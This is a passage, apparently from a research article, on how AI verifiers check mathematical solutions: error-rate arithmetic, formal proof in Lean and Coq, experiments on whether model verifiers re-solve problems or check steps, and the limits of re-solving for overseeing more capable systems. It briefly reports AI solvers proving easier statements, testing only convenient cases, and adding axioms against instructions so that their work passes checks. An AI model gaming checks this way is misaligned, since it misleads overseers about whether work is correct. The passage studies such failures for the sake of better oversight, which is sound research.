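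With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. When the same models instead picked the best of 32 attempts for each problem, they scored between 21% and 38%. This comparison measures the whole system, including the revisions, so it doesn't show how much the five checks contributed.

If each check misses a given error 20% of the time and the misses are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But a sound 100-step proof must then pass 500 judgments. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per judgment, it passes 61% of the time, compared with 90% for a single check. With a rate of 1%, it almost never passes. Huang and Yang did not measure either error rate, but they observed that the verifier seldom missed critical errors and sometimes flagged steps that mathematicians would consider complete. A false alarm does less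 harm in their system than in this calculation, because the solver can clarify the proof and try again.

The model may also miss the same error every time. If it cannot recognise a tenth of errors, no number of checks will catch them. If false alarms also tend to recur on the same few lines, a sound proof that passes once will probably pass again, so repeated checks will reject fewer sound proofs than they would if false alarms were independent.

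Results from Huang, Tang and colleagues suggest that both kinds of mistake recur across checks. On 1,000 human-graded olympiad proofs, GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs and about 34% of the incorrect ones in a single check. With up to three rounds of checking, on the whole proof, its halves and its quarters, it accepted 85.0% of the correct proofs and 18.4% of the incorrect ones. If the proofs had instead gone through three independent checks with the original error rates, only 77% of the correct ones and 4% of the incorrect ones would have passed all three. The comparison is rough, because checking a quarter of a proof differs from checking all of it.

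Some of those apparent false alarms were real errors that the human graders had missed. The researchers examined 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but graders had labelled correct. It had found a critical error in ten and a minor one in six, and its other four objections were baseless. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless.

A majority vote among the checks, by contrast, barely improved the results. Most checks may miss a subtle error. If each of five independent checks has a 40% chance of finding an error, at least one finds it 92% of the time, but a majority finds it only 32% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore treat a single reported error as decisive.

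### Faults that local checks miss

The arithmetic so far assumes that every fault is in a line the checker examines. But some faults lie in what the solution leaves out or in how its lines fit together. A checker that tests only whether each written line looks right can miss these faults on every pass.

One such fault is an omitted case. Suppose a solver has to prove that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every whole number n. The solver writes n as 2k + 1, gets n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), and notes that either k or k + 1 is even, so the result is divisible by 8. The algebra is right, but writing n as 2k + 1 leaves out all the even numbers, and the claim is false for n = 2. To find the fault, a checker has to determine whether the cases cover everything in the problem.

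A solution to a misread question can likewise be valid at every line, as when Ana's solver counted pens instead of notebooks. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* that AI systems working on hard problems sometimes misread a requirement, prove a similar statement or test only convenient cases, and then appear to have succeeded. Their own system has a separate reviewer compare each solution with the original problem. The reviewer doesn't see the solver's private reasoning, so it is less likely to adopt the solver's interpretation.

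Solvers also cite theorems whose conditions aren't met. Under the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed interval, one that includes its endpoints, has a largest value. A solver might apply the theorem to f(x) = x for x strictly between 0 and 1. This function is continuous, but it has no largest value because the interval leaves out its endpoints. A checker that uses only the rule "continuous functions have largest values" will accept the step, so it needs the theorem's full statement.

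A step can also rely on something that an earlier step has changed. This happened in a false proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1879, Alfred Kempe tried to free a colour for a region with five neighbours by swapping two colours along a connected chain of regions, and sometimes then swapping the colours of a second chain. Either swap works alone, but the first can change the chain that the second depends on. Gonthier (2008) reports in *Formal Proof* that it took ten years for anyone to notice the error. To find it, a checker would have had to test the second swap on the map as it stood after the first.

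Finally, a solution can compress many steps into a phrase such as "clearly" or "the other cases are similar". The checker has to reconstruct the missing argument to find out whether it is routine or impossible. In a long proof with many gaps, readers may doubt the result but be unable to point to a faulty line. All mathematicians compress their arguments to some extent, so rejecting every gap would mean rejecting most published proofs. *Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2019) describes the resulting puzzle. Mathematicians usually regard a proof as correct if a complete formal derivation exists, but the proofs they write look very different from such derivations, which are complex and fragile.

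### Formal proof

A computer checks every inference in a *formal proof* down to the basic rules of logic and the axioms, the statements that mathematicians accept without proof. The proof must establish a cited theorem's conditions before applying it, and a proof by cases must cover every case required by the statement being proved.

Formal checking also keeps errors from accumulating. If a checker wrongly rejected one valid line in a million, a sound proof of 17 million lines would have about 1 chance in 24 million of passing. Checking proofs of that length is practical only because a program applies the same exact rules every time.

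A kernel can be small enough for people to check by hand. The kernel of HOL Light, a proof-checking program like Lean, has fewer than 500 lines of code, according to *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof*.

For a long time, formal proofs took too much work for most mathematicians. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years. AI has since made translating proofs into formal language much faster. In 2026, Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers.

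### The four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered a smallest one. Their proof lists arrangements of regions and shows that such a map must contain at least one of them. It could then be reduced to a smaller map that also needs five colours, which is a contradiction.

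Many mathematicians remained doubtful. Nobody could verify the computer's part by hand, and the part meant for human readers was extremely long. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) report in *The Four-Colour Theorem* that they started reading the proof to convince themselves the theorem was true, but soon gave up. To check one part, they would have had to write programs and enter descriptions of about 1,400 graphs by hand. They decided it would be easier to make their own proof, using the same general approach, and finished it in a year.

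Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas proved the four color theorem again instead of checking Appel and Haken's proof step by step. Their success was strong evidence that the theorem was true, but it didn't show that each step of the earlier proof was valid. The new proof was easier to check. It used 633 arrangements, and it needed only 32 rules for the part of the argument where the old proof used more than 300. They also wrote out that part so that a reader could check it by hand in a few months or by computer in a few minutes.

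The new proof still relied on ordinary computer programs, and running a program repeatedly can't reveal a mistake that its programmer made. In 2000, Gonthier and colleagues formally proved that part of the code met its specification, the description of what it was supposed to do. But the specification itself could have been wrong, so they formalised the whole theorem, including the mathematical argument around the code, and finished in 2005. The proof-checking program Coq verified every step. In *The Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier explains that people need to review only the statement of the theorem, and that the other 99.8% of the work is self-checking.

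### The Riemann hypothesis

Formal checking now extends to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, long before anyone could have read the code.

Alpöge's proof was run through several checkers because a checker's kernel can itself have faults. According to Xena, Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. Using independently written checkers reduces this risk, although Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separate programmers sometimes make the same mistakes. Two of the checkers have also been formally proved, assuming standard set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run any code hidden in the original files.

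Volunteers also had to check that the proof didn't assume what it was meant to prove. Lean lets an author add axioms, so a proof can compile simply because an added axiom assumes the result. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the files from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, were identical to the official versions, so nobody had altered a definition there.

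Only a tiny part of the code needed human judgment. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, identifies two files as the whole claim and the other 175,185 as its proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis 16 months before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Alpöge's argument.

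### What people still have to check

People still have to check that a formal statement means what its author intended, as the faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. This is harder when the statement relies on new definitions. According to Xena, one Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

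Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The company Axiom has proved it in Lean, using a statement that depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena reports no known careful check of the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since an error in one of them would probably have made the theorem false. But some errors make a theorem easier to prove. For example, if a faulty definition describes objects that can't exist, any claim about all such objects is automatically true.

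Some of this work can be automated once people have agreed on a statement. In the forum thread *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, Patel (2025) reports using a program called SafeVerify to compare AI-written Lean solutions with the original problems. Of 234 solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 that compiled, 203 passed. Most failures in the experiment came from a command that settles a claim by running compiled code, which SafeVerify doesn't allow. Some solutions by another Claude model added axioms despite instructions not to.

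No such program can check whether a formal statement correctly represents a problem written in ordinary language. Lean can verify that 5n + 3(12 − n) = 44 implies n = 4, but not that the equation describes Ana's purchases or that n is the number to be found.

Zhang and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they turned physics olympiad problems into Lean theorems. They used a separate AI reviewer to compare each formal statement with the original text and figures before the solver tried to prove it. The reviewer rejected statements that left out a physical law or a value from a figure, were true regardless of the physics, or already assumed the answer. Once a statement passed, the system froze it so that the solver couldn't replace it with something easier to prove.

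## What language-model verifiers actually do

A proof-checking program like Lean's kernel can only check steps, but a language model asked to verify a solution can check the steps, re-solve the problem, or do some of each. The prompt alone doesn't determine which it does, so researchers also read the reasoning a model writes before its verdict and look at which solutions it accepts.

### What developers instruct verifiers to do

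Some developers explicitly ask the model to re-solve the problem. For *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge which of two chatbot responses is better. They prompted the models to sort each task into chat or reasoning. For chat, the model writes a list of criteria and applies them. For reasoning, which includes mathematics and code, it solves the question itself, writes down its answer, and evaluates both responses against that answer. The largest models reached up to 91.8% accuracy on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, a test of such judgments, compared with 73% for the best earlier model. It is unclear how much of this gain came from solving first, because the models also went through two rounds of training, the second of which rewarded them only for choosing the better response.

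In *ODSA*, the verifier sees a proposed answer without the working. It first tries to refute the answer and solves the problem itself only if it fails. When the proposed solution is a program, the verifier sees the whole program and is not told to solve the problem. A separate instance of the same model directs the work, and its prompt describes an objection to an answer as "a rival opinion to test, never proof", because the verifier never saw the derivation. Removing verification lowered accuracy by 4.0 and 3.3 percentage points for two models and raised it by 3.3 for a third. With only 50 problems and three runs, these differences could be due to chance.

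*AgentV-RL* prompts one verifier to check a solution's steps forward and another to check them backward from the conclusion. The forward verifier first lists the checks to make, before making any. It then works through the list, running short Python programs where a calculation needs confirming, and gives a verdict. The backward verifier follows the same three stages. When the verdicts are used to decide whether the solver should revise its work, the system accepts a solution only if both verifiers accept it. A simpler prompt used for comparison tells the verifier not to re-solve the problem beyond a single small derivation.

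A prompt can forbid re-solving, but the verifier still sees the problem and can work out an answer. It usually sees the solver's answer too. The step checker in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) must judge whether each step can be derived from the problem and the earlier steps. But it also receives the later steps, to help it understand where the solution is going, so it can read the final answer before it judges the first step.

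Other prompts don't tell the verifier whether to re-solve the problem or check each step. The main prompt that Zhou and colleagues used, for example, asks the verifier to identify any mistakes, explain its thinking and then call the response correct or incorrect. Their study is therefore useful for seeing what models do when the prompt doesn't specify a method.

### Fifteen models verifying each other

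Zhou and colleagues used 14 openly available models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, each as both solver and verifier. Their 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 mathematics problems (from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions), 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. They measured each problem's difficulty by the average rate at which all 15 models solved it.

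Each of the 15 solver models made 64 attempts at each problem, and the researchers picked eight of them, four right and four wrong where possible. Every verifier then judged all 120 selected solutions to each problem.

The verifiers accepted correct solutions less often as problems got harder, but how often they rejected incorrect ones showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Both results held in mathematics, knowledge and reasoning.

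The verifiers' written reasoning suggests why they rejected correct solutions. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob draws from six balls, two of which share a colour, and returning either of those two makes the bags match, so the probability is 1/3. A small model got this right. GPT-4o also counted six possible draws and two favourable ones, but then gave 1/5 as its answer and rejected the solution.

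In another problem, the solver had to decide whether some statements about mammals and teeth imply that platypuses are reptiles. The statements include that platypuses are mammals but not that mammals can't be reptiles, so the official answer is "uncertain". The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, called the solver's reasoning mostly correct but rejected the solution because the verifier's own answer was "no".

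To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's verifications for signs that GPT-4o had solved the problem itself, and compare any such solution with the known answer. On hard problems, GPT-4o's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections.

That leaves about 61% of wrongful rejections with other causes, such as a mistaken objection to a valid step. The 39.1% is also a loose measure of re-solving, because GPT-4.1-mini's instructions were to count even a partial or implicit solution. A step checker that miscalculated 3 × 12 while examining one line could therefore count as having solved part of the problem. A mistake in the verifier's reasoning also may not have caused the rejection.

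### Where re-solving explains the results

A pure re-solver accepts correct solutions at its own solve rate, so its true positive rate falls as problems get harder. This matches the clearest trend in the study. Re-solving could also explain the flat true negative rates, because if wrong answers rarely match, a re-solver rejects nearly all wrong solutions at any difficulty.

Re-solving also explains why the average of the two rates fell below 50%, the score expected from random guessing, on the hardest reasoning questions. Some of these questions have only three options. A re-solver that always gets such a question wrong never accepts a correct solution. When the solver is also wrong, the two choose the same wrong option about half the time, so the re-solver rejects only about half of the wrong solutions. Its average is therefore about 25%. Zhou and colleagues give this explanation themselves,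 and they found no such dip in mathematics or on questions with ten options, where two wrong answers are less likely to match.

On problems of medium difficulty, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, with a correlation above 0.9. This is weaker evidence for re-solving, because knowing more algebra helps with both solving equations and spotting bad steps.

### Where it fails

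On hard mathematics problems, better solvers were hardly better verifiers. The average of the rates at which verifiers accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones levelled off at around 65%. For example, on problems that models got right in 20% to 30% of attempts overall, Qwen3-32B had a solve rate of about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both averaged about 70% as verifiers. For a pure re-solver, raising the solve rate by 20 points raises this average by at least 10 points, however often its wrong answers match the ones it is checking.

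Results on easy problems also don't fit pure re-solving. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems. If they verified only by re-solving, both would have verified solutions to these problems almost perfectly, but their verification scores differed by about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model can know how to solve a problem and still overlook a subtle error in someone else's solution. A re-solver would not need to notice the error because it could compare the answers.

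Verification differed most from re-solving when the researchers changed the solver but kept the verifier and the problems the same. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. A pure re-solver accepts a wrong solution only if it reaches the same wrong answer, so Qwen2.5-72B would have had to match Qwen3-32B's wrong answers 83% of the time and could have solved at most 17% of those problems. That much agreement on wrong answers is unlikely when answers are open-ended. In Althoubi's measurements on MATH-500, even two wrong answers from the same small model matched only about half the time.

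A more likely explanation is that the verifier accepted the solution because it read convincingly. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to look for surface errors in wrong solutions, such as contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes and missing final answers. Wrong solutions from stronger solvers contained fewer of these errors. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum. Its solution stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted the same case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Strong solvers more often made one early mistake, such as leaving out a case, and reasoned consistently from there.

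So the verifiers were reading the steps, but they weren't good step checkers. A sound step checker would reject a wrong solution however well it was written. A verifier that accepts 83% of wrong solutions is judging something closer to whether the text reads like a good solution. This is neither re-solving nor step checking, and it works worst on the solvers whose errors are hardest to see.

The length of the verifications is another sign that models do not always re-solve problems in full. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens (words or pieces of words) when verifying a smaller model's solution, compared with 482 when solving the problem on its own. It may have re-solved some problems more briefly, but 193 tokens is short for both a complete solution and a comparison.

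In mathematics, Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B with two other prompts, one requiring it to solve the problem first and one telling it to grade the solution step by step. With both, as with the original prompt, it accepted more correct solutions on easier problems and missed more errors by stronger solvers. Either the verifier followed much the same procedure each time, or these two trends are too general to distinguish one procedure from another.

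Unlike the other models in the study, the two that reason at length before answering also rejected more wrong solutions on easier problems. Re-solving more often would produce this result, since a better solver is less likely to make the same errors as the solution it is checking, but so would checking the steps more carefully.

### Solving the problem instead of checking it

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that some reasoning models, when asked to check solutions step by step, tried to solve the problem from scratch instead. Those models often gave their final decision in the wrong format, so the researchers couldn't extract a verdict. The researchers suspect the re-solving comes from training, which mostly rewards such models for solving problems.

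This was one of several ways the checks failed. Some ran until they reached the length limit, and others repeated themselves endlessly. Changing a few words of the instructions could also shift a model's score by three or four points. The researchers don't report how many failures came from solving, so we know that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

A little training on example checks mostly fixed these problems. Khalifa and colleagues had a model write many step-by-step checks and kept 1,000 of reasonable length whose judgments agreed with human labels for every step. They trained several models to imitate those checks. All of the models became more accurate, and all but one gave fewer unusable verdicts. The models learned from the examples to stay with the given solution, although the researchers had selected the examples only by length and agreement with the labels. A check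 in which the model had quietly solved the problem and compared each line with its own work would have passed the same filter.

### Right answers with faulty steps

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 solutions by 12 language models to problems from four sources, ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Many of the solutions reach the right answer through a faulty step. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest faulty step in each solution or found every step correct. One problem was to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduced 568° to 208°, then used a false rule about cosines and answered 28 instead of 152. The experts marked the line with the false rule.

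Faulty steps were more common behind right answers on harder problems.

| Source of problems | Level | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 51.8% |

Zhou and colleagues' study also used problems from OlympiadBench and counted every solution with a right answer as correct. Given these figures, some of the rejections it counted as wrongful that did not involve a solving mistake may have been justified objections to a faulty step.

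The benchmark also tests whether verifiers do more than compare answers. Of its 759 faulty solutions to Omni-MATH problems, 500 have wrong answers and 259 have right ones. A perfect re-solver could flag at most the 500 with wrong answers, or 66% of the faulty solutions, and would still have to find the faulty step in each one it flagged.

Zheng and colleagues score verifiers with the F1 score, here the harmonic mean of two rates. These are the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier finds the earliest error and the share of sound solutions it accepts. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower rate, so a verifier that accepts or rejects everything scores badly. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 82.4 on Omni-MATH. To reach that score, it must have found the earliest error in at least 70% of the faulty solutions, even if it accepted every sound one. That is about 532 solutions, and only 500 of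 the faulty solutions have wrong answers. So o1-mini must have found the earliest error in at least 30 or so solutions with right answers. It couldn't have found those errors by comparing final answers, but it could still have solved the problems itself and compared its intermediate results with the solver's.

Most other models from that time did far worse. GPT-4o scored 53.5 on Omni-MATH, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics scored 12.7. On the easier MATH problems, the Qwen model accepted 97% of sound solutions but found the error in only 15% of faulty ones. A verifier like this has a high true positive rate mainly because it rarely reports an error.

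The experts, too, relied on knowing the answer. Although they only had to find errors, they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem, which made them slower and less accurate. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions but still told them to inspect every step. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions being checked because too few experts agreed. This suggests that even people who check steps may need some ability to solve the problem.

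### Training on verdicts strengthens step checking

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) found that training a model to give correct verdicts did not simply make it a better re-solver, as might be expected if models often re-solve. In the experiment, a model read a numbered solution, wrote out its reasoning, labeled each step as valid or invalid, and then said whether the final answer was correct. It received a reward of 1 if this last verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, regardless of the step labels. The model produced several such responses for each solution, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers call the method TIPS.

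Training on 3,200 solutions made the models' step labels much more accurate. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, and a version of the same model without extended reasoning rose from 63.8 to 77.7. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two much larger models from 2026, scored about 79 without special training. The older o1-mini scored higher than all of them, at 87.9.

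Fan and colleagues explain the result by how rewards affect the written reasoning. If a response finds the faulty step, its verdict is more likely to be right, so training reinforces reasoning that finds faulty steps. They support this with an inequality:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

Here Z is the written reasoning, Y is the list of true step labels, D is whether the answer is right, and R is what the model has extracted from the problem and solution before it starts writing. The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about the steps. The first term on the right, H(D | R), is the uncertainty about D before any reasoning. The next term, H_b(P_e), is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability P_e, the verifier's error rate. The last term is the uncertainty about D that would remain if all the step labels were known.

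Suppose right and wrong answers are equally likely at the start, the verdicts are 90% accurate, and the step labels fully determine whether the answer is right. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

But the inequality doesn't rule out re-solving. If a verifier solves the problem and gets a different answer, that gives it information about the steps, namely that at least one is wrong, but not which one. The bound can't exceed one bit, because the verdict is yes or no, while finding the first error in a five-step solution, or finding that there is none, can take up to 2.6 bits. The better evidence for step checking is therefore the rise on ProcessBench, where a verifier gets credit for a faulty solution only if it finds the step with the first error.

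The researchers also tested whether the model had simply become better at solving problems. They trained the version without extended reasoning to solve mathematics problems instead, rewarding it for correct answers.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2026 solve rate | HMMT February 2026 solve rate | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 36.4% | 63.8 |
| Solving problems | 55.8% | 33.3% | 62.8 |
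| Giving verdicts (TIPS) | 53.3% | 31.8% | 77.7 |

Training on solving slightly raised the solve rate on one of two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, and lowered it on the other, but did not improve step checking. Training on verdicts improved step checking by 14 points without improving the solve rate on either competition. So a model can become a much better step checker without becoming a better solver, which would be hard to explain if it were just re-solving problems more often.

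The gain depended on written reasoning. When the model had to give labels straight away, the same training improved its ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points. The labels are still imperfect. Two annotators examined 60 solutions that the trained Instruct model had checked and found that it had located the first error correctly in 47 and explained the error correctly in 38 of those 47.

Training on verdicts doesn't always have this effect. As Qwen2.5-7B trained, its verdicts quickly became more accurate, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut for predicting whether an answer was wrong without finding the error in the solution. Re-solving the problem would be one such shortcut, but they did not test for it. Gains were also smaller when the verifier checked the actions of AI agents, such as searching the web or using software.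 An agent can fail by leaving out a necessary action, and then there may be no faulty step to find.

### Tests that tell the procedures apart

A verifier's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not show what determined the verdict. Four tests look at the verdicts instead. Each uses a case where a re-solver and a step checker should respond differently. The examples in the table are based on Ana's problem where possible.

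| Test | What the verifier receives | Re-solver | Step checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling errors | A solution with two errors that reaches the right answer, 4 | Accepts | Rejects, citing step 3 |
| Planted reference answer | A sound solution with the answer 4, and a reference answer of 5 | Rejects if it relies on the reference | Accepts |
| Answer removed | The faulty solution cut off after step 3 | Has no answer to compare | Rejects, citing step 3 |
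| Unsolved problem | A sound solution to a problem the verifier gets wrong | Rejects | Accepts |

The cancelling-errors test could use the 521 solutions already in ProcessBench that have right answers but faulty steps. Researchers would need to report results on these separately from results on solutions with wrong answers. They should also include sound solutions to the same problems, since a verifier that rejects everything would otherwise pass.

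The planted answer can give misleading results. A re-solver that relies on its own work would get 4 and ignore the planted 5, while a step checker might accept the 5 because the prompt appears to present it as correct. A better test would use a prompt that requires the verifier to solve the problem first, like the one in Chen and colleagues' system. The tester would insert a plausible wrong solution in place of the verifier's own and let the verifier continue from there. If it accepted 90% of sound solutions normally and 60% with the planted answer, the planted answer would have changed a third of its acceptances into rejections.

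With the answer removed, a verifier can still solve the problem, but it has no final answer to compare with its own. It could still compare intermediate results, so the best place to cut the solution off is after a step that a different solution method would not contain. Testers can also remove the steps and leave only the answer, as *ODSA* does. If a verifier is just as accurate without the steps, they were probably not helping it much.

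Testing a verifier on problems it cannot solve is most relevant to checking systems more capable than the verifier. Zhou and colleagues' method provides most of what this test needs, because they measured each model's solve rate from 64 attempts. If a model fails all 64, its true solve rate is probably below 5%, so it would accept fewer than 5% of correct solutions if it verified only by re-solving. The test should also include faulty solutions, and count a solution as correct only if its reasoning is sound. A verifier that accepted 60% of the sound solutions and 20% of the faulty ones would be getting information from the steps that it could not get by re-solving the problem. Hard2Verify, a benchmark of step-level verification on open-ended problems, extends this kind of testing to harder mathematics.

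Reading a good solution can show a verifier how to solve the problem, so it may re-solve the problem with that help instead of checking each step. To tell this apart from step checking, testers could change one line of a correct solution so that it no longer follows from the earlier lines, while leaving the method and final answer unchanged. A verifier that has only learned the method from the solution would still get the same answer and accept it, while a step checker would object to the changed line.

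## Why re-solving stops at the verifier's own ability

The case against using re-solving to oversee abler systems has four premises:

1. A re-solver's verdict depends on the solution only through its final answer.
2. The verdict is informative only so far as the re-solver's own answer tends to be right.
3. On tasks beyond the re-solver's ability, its own answer is rarely right.
4. People need oversight most on such tasks.

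If all four are true, re-solving cannot provide oversight where people need it most.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of re-solving. Premise 3 is also close to a definition, since a task is beyond a verifier's ability when the verifier's solve rate on it is near zero.

Premise 4 depends on what people want from more capable systems. If the verifier could do a task reliably, people could use its answer and wouldn't need the solver, so they would turn to the solver mainly for work the verifier can't do. Easier tasks still need oversight, because an AI system can do harm with work that a weaker model could also have done. Re-solving is therefore still useful, but only for tasks within the verifier's ability.

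Premise 2 needs the most care because the strength of a match as evidence also depends on how often wrong answers coincide. Suppose an able solver gets 90% of a set of hard problems right, the verifier gets 2% right, and two wrong answers are the same 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 solutions, the verifier accepts 18 of the 900 correct ones and about 10 of the 100 incorrect ones. Only 65% of the solutions it accepts are correct, compared with 90% of the whole batch. Of the 972 it rejects, 91% are correct, so a rejection is almost no evidence of whether a solution is right or wrong.

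If the verifier's wrong answers matched the solver's only 0.1% of the time, more than 99% of the accepted solutions would be correct, but the verifier would still accept only 18 of the 900 correct ones. A re-solver working beyond its ability therefore typically fails by rejecting correct solutions, however rarely it shares the solver's errors.

### Grading questions the verifier got wrong

Real verifiers don't only re-solve, so the argument doesn't settle how well they do on problems they can't solve. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured this in *No Free Labels* with 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered all 200, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses.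 The researchers set aside the 14% on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

Five of the models also served as verifiers. Because people had graded each model's own answers, the researchers could separate the questions a verifier had answered correctly from those it had missed. They measured its agreement with the human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Each verifier graded the responses with no reference answer, with a reference it had written itself, and with one written by a person.

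| Verifier | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, own reference | Questions it got wrong, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

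All five verifiers agreed with people less on questions the verifiers themselves had got wrong. With a human reference, they graded the same responses far better, so the main problem was the lack of a correct answer to compare with, rather than responses to hard questions being harder to grade. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more when it had a human reference than GPT-4o did without one.

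Asking a verifier to write its own reference turns it into an explicit re-solver. On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, it did about as badly when it compared responses with its own wrong answer as when it had no reference and was free to check their reasoning. The margins of error on these two figures are about 0.14, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from checking the reasoning.

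The researchers also edited the human references so that each reached a wrong final answer, and the verifiers then rejected many correct responses. On questions that GPT-4o had got right, agreement with people, averaged over all five verifiers, was 0.69 with the correct reference, 0.50 with a random reference from a different question, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong one. A wrong reference was therefore worse than none, and a re-solver working beyond its ability is in the same position because it checks responses against its own wrong answer. In some cases, though, a verifier detected that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

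### Judging accuracy and solving accuracy

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) had already found that models judge about as well as they solve. Verifiers had to choose the correct one of two responses. To build the pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response by the same model, so writing style offered little clue to which was correct. Verifiers saw each pair once in each order and scored only if their choices favoured the correct response overall.

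The researchers then had four models solve the same questions.

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
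| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

The overall figures are close to what pure re-solving would produce. A judge that only re-solved each problem, and declared a tie whenever neither response matched its own answer, would score exactly its solve rate, because JudgeBench counts ties as failures. The prompt partly explains this match, because it required the models to write their own answer before comparing the responses.

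Re-solving explains the results by subject less well. In mathematics, all four models judged better than they solved, Gemini by 27 points. Either they could spot errors in problems they couldn't solve, or seeing two candidate answers helped them find the right one. In coding, all four judged worse than they solved. Two correct programs can look different, so having written one is less help in recognising another. Gemini's 26.2% is about what random guessing would score, because a guesser picks the correct response in both orders a quarter of the time.

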